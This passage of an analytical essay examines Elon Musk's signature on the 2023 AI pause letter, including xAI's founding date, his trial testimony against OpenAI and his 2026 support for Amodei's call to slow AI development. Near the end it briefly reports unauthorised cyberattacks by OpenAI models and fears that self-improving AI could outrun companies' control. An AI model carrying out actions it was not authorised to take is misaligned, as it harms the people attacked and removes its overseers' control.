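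The stricter reading is therefore the better default, but it allows for reservations. A signer who would have been content to see the labs comply has not misled anyone by disliking the wording or doubting that the labs would comply. Bengio easily meets that standard, and Marcus probably does, given how hard he defended the moratorium. Mostaque's case is doubtful because he rejected the six-month pause, and VICE recorded no public proposal from him for an alternative.

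Russell signed the 2025 statement, which uses the word "prohibition". He nonetheless said, in a comment quoted by The Daily Beast, that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Ball joined OpenAI and in July 2026 signed the AI employees' letter on pacing development, as thezvi reported, which calls for work on the tools and mechanisms he had complained were missing.

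## Elon Musk's changing account of his signature

Elon Musk was the letter's most famous signer, and both TIME and Reuters put his name in their headlines. He had founded his own AI company, xAI, less than three weeks before the letter came out, and he didn't disclose this when he signed. He has since said that he never expected a pause, knew signing was futile, and
considered the letter non-binding.

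| Date | What Musk did or said |
|---|---|
| 9 March 2023 | founded X.AI Corp. in Nevada |
| by 29 March 2023 | signed the pause letter |
| 16 June 2023 | said he had not thought anyone would agree to pause |
| July 2023 | launched xAI publicly |
| early November 2023 | released Grok, xAI's first model |
| 5 November 2023 | wrote that he had signed "knowing it was futile" |
| probably September 2025 | gave a deposition in his lawsuit against OpenAI |
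| 30 April 2026 | testified that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" |
| 12 September 2026 | backed a call by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, to slow AI development |

### Whether the company or the signature came first

If Musk founded xAI after signing the letter, he may simply have given up on a pause, but if he founded it before, he already had a competitor's interest in a pause when he signed.

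The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a live report from the 2026 trial, places Musk's signature shortly before he incorporated xAI. That order is almost certainly reversed. The Nevada filing gives 9 March 2023 as the company's founding date, while the letter is dated 22 March. Musk's signature was public by 29 March, when Perrigo reported it.

FLI collected some signatures weeks before it released the letter, so Musk could in principle have signed a draft before 9 March. But the letter calls for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI didn't release until 14 March. Any draft he saw before the 9th would probably have been substantially different.

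OpenAI, which countersued Musk in April 2025, puts the events in the same order as the filing. The Digital Insider's *OpenAI counter-sues Elon Musk for attempts to 'take down' AI rival* quotes OpenAI's claim that Musk "quietly created" xAI in March 2023 and backed the moratorium days later. The Verge may have confused xAI's incorporation with its public launch in July 2023.

Readers of the letter could not easily have known about Musk's new company, because FLI listed him as the head of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter. But they could see that Mostaque, another signer with a commercial interest, ran an AI company.

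### What he said in 2023

At VivaTech, a technology conference in France, Musk said on 16 June, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*). He had wanted to say "for the record" that he thought labs should pause.

Many other signers had the same doubt, as did some people who hadn't signed. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, guessed in March that the people behind the letter meant it as "a conversation starter". Musk's doubt is therefore easy to believe, even though he voiced it at VivaTech more than two months after signing, when the labs had already ignored the request.

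Musk warned at VivaTech of "potentially a catastrophic outcome" if people were careless in creating artificial general intelligence. He thought a good outcome was most likely, but repeated his call for strong regulation.

Musk next explained his signature during an argument about Grok. According to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Admits Signing Open Letter On AI Limits 'Was Futile'*, an X user pointed out that Musk had supported the letter and then introduced his own AI model about six months later. Musk replied that he had signed "knowing it was futile" and had just wanted to be "on record as recommending a pause".

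Musk said in June that he had not thought anyone would agree to a pause, and in November that he had known nobody would. The later, stronger wording helped him, since it is hard to accuse someone of undermining a pause that was never going to happen. Both statements qualify his support but do not reverse it, because he said each time that he had recommended a pause. He expressed no regret about signing and did not say that a pause would have been a bad idea.

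The letter asked labs to pause training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. xAI said it had developed Grok over the previous four months, so work began around July, before a six-month pause starting in late March would have ended. But xAI's own announcement ranked this first Grok below GPT-4, so training it was compatible with the letter's wording. Musk nevertheless promoted Grok as far more advanced than existing models, which, if true, would have made it the kind of system the letter was about.

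### What he said under oath

Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, accusing the company of abandoning its founding mission. OpenAI's lawyers questioned him about the letter during the case.

They first did so in a deposition, which the court released in February 2026. Press reports disagree about when he gave it. Particle.news' *Musk Deposition Alleges ChatGPT Was Tied to Suicides* gives September 2025, which is probably right because lawyers in the same case questioned Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, on 1 October 2025, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*.

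Bizz Buzz reported that the pause letter came up in the deposition alongside Musk's criticism of OpenAI's safety record. Musk said that lawsuits linked ChatGPT to users' suicides and that there were no such cases about Grok. The allegations in those lawsuits were still unproven when the transcript came out.

This comparison can't explain why Musk signed, because the lawsuits came after the letter. At most, it supports the letter's warning about companies racing to deploy AI. The comparison also served his case against OpenAI, as he suggested.

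At the trial in Oakland, California, on 30 April 2026, OpenAI's lead counsel, William Savitt, tried to show that Musk held OpenAI to standards he didn't apply to himself. Savitt showed emails in which Musk seemed comfortable with OpenAI becoming less open, then asked whether xAI had made its advanced versions of Grok open source. "No, but it will," Musk said. Savitt then asked why Musk had not disclosed his plans for xAI when he signed the pause letter. According to The Verge, Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" and that hundreds of other people had signed it.

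Both points are true, but neither really answers the question. Musk was free to build xAI because the letter had no legal force, but that doesn't explain why he kept quiet about it while asking other companies to stop. He may have meant that signing an open letter carries no duty to disclose business plans. That view is reasonable for most signers, but much less so for Musk, who was named in the headlines and whose opinion carried weight partly because readers didn't think of him as a competitor.

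The answer also fits poorly with what he said in 2023. Someone who signs to put a recommendation on record wants people to notice his name, but at the trial Musk treated his as one among hundreds.

The trial did little to test his sincerity. *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told both sides that day not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity. She also told Musk's lawyers that, despite these risks, their client was "creating a company that is in the exact same space". The jury later sided with OpenAI, but the case was about OpenAI's move away from nonprofit status, so the verdict doesn't settle why Musk signed.

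### Whether he wanted rivals slowed

By his own account, Musk favoured a pause, doubted it would happen and competed when it didn't. This position is coherent, because someone who thinks a race is dangerous but unstoppable may still prefer to be in it, especially if he distrusts whoever is leading.

By 2023, Musk already had a habit of founding new competitors because he distrusted the existing ones. He helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. Later, he wrote to Gabe Newell, head of the games company Valve, that he had "lost confidence" in OpenAI's ability to play that role against Google DeepMind, and he decided to try through Tesla instead. The email came up at the trial, as The Verge reported in *Musk says xAI probably won't be the first to get to AGI*. His calls for regulation also count in his favour, because strong rules would presumably have applied to xAI too.

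This account doesn't fit the dates well. Musk founded xAI before the letter came out, so he didn't wait for the pause to fail before competing. The account could still be true if he was so sure the pause would fail that he prepared in advance, but then he was asking others to pause while he prepared to compete with them.

In its counterclaims, OpenAI alleged that Musk supported the moratorium "to stall OpenAI while all others, most notably Musk, caught up". It also wrote on X that his later actions were "bad-faith tactics to slow down OpenAI", according to KSL's *OpenAI countersues Elon Musk, claims harassment*.

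The letter's terms would have suited a newcomer, which could have trained models up to GPT-4's level while OpenAI, having already built GPT-4, would have had to stop there. Musk was also openly unhappy with OpenAI at the time. Fortune (2023) quotes his complaint in February 2023 that OpenAI had started as an open-source nonprofit and become something else, and reports that competing with it was one of xAI's aims.

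Savitt argued at the trial that this was a pattern. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* describes Savitt implying, over hours of questioning, that Musk's safety concerns grew whenever somebody else was in charge. Musk had testified that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to profit from it, but he then acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. OpenAI (2025) describes X.AI Corp. in its counterclaims as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked in her closing argument why Musk hadn't made xAI an open-source nonprofit if he believed AI had to be developed that way.

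That is good evidence that Musk didn't follow his own stated principles, but weaker evidence about why he signed. OpenAI was his opponent in court, and the order of events shows that he had a motive without showing that he acted on it. There are also several reasons to doubt that stalling OpenAI was his main purpose:

- FLI, not Musk, wrote the letter and chose the GPT-4 threshold, though Reuters reported that the Musk Foundation was FLI's main funder, which makes suspicion understandable.
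- A six-month pause might have cost OpenAI little, since by Altman's account it wasn't training GPT-5 anyway.
- Six months was not enough for xAI to catch up. Grok came out more than a month after such a pause would have ended, and it was still weaker than GPT-4.

If Musk already believed in March that the letter was futile, that also weakens OpenAI's explanation, because he couldn't have expected to stall a rival with a pause that wouldn't happen. It doesn't rule the explanation out, though, because signing took almost no effort. Even a tiny chance of slowing OpenAI would have made it worthwhile, and the publicity could embarrass OpenAI whether or not it paused.

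The claim that Musk signed in order to stall OpenAI is unproven and probably too simple. It is much harder to answer the weaker criticism that he had a financial interest in the pause and didn't tell the people he was trying to persuade. That criticism holds even if he sincerely feared AI, since people can want something for both good and selfish reasons. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, made a similar complaint before Grok came out, criticising Musk for hiring an AI team while endorsing the letter.

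Disclosing xAI would have done Musk little harm if he wanted every lab to pause. He could have announced the company in March and promised that it would respect the same limit. In his 2023 remarks about the letter, he spoke of what he had recommended to others and made no such promise for xAI.

### "Dario is right"

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that he feared self-improving AI systems could advance faster than companies' ability to control them. He also cited recent cyberattacks that OpenAI models had carried out without authorisation.

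Altman agreed the same day, and Musk followed with three words: "Dario is right." Brewster (2026), in *'Dario is right'*, reported both replies.

This is some evidence that Musk's support for slowing down was more than a tactic against OpenAI. By then xAI was an established developer, so an industry-wide slowdown would have restrained it too, whereas in 2023 he could ask for a pause at GPT-4's level knowing that xAI was far below it. He was also agreeing with the heads of two competitors, one of whom he had just fought in court.

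But his incentives hadn't entirely changed. That spring he had testified that xAI was one of several companies working towards AGI and probably wouldn't be the first to reach it. A company that expects to be behind its competitors can still gain if everyone slows down, particularly if the leaders have to slow down most.

Musk also did not renew the 2023 request, and his reply doesn't mention the pause letter. Amodei was asking for slower progress, not a six-month halt at a fixed level, and someone could support one and reject the other. Musk didn't say what xAI would do differently.
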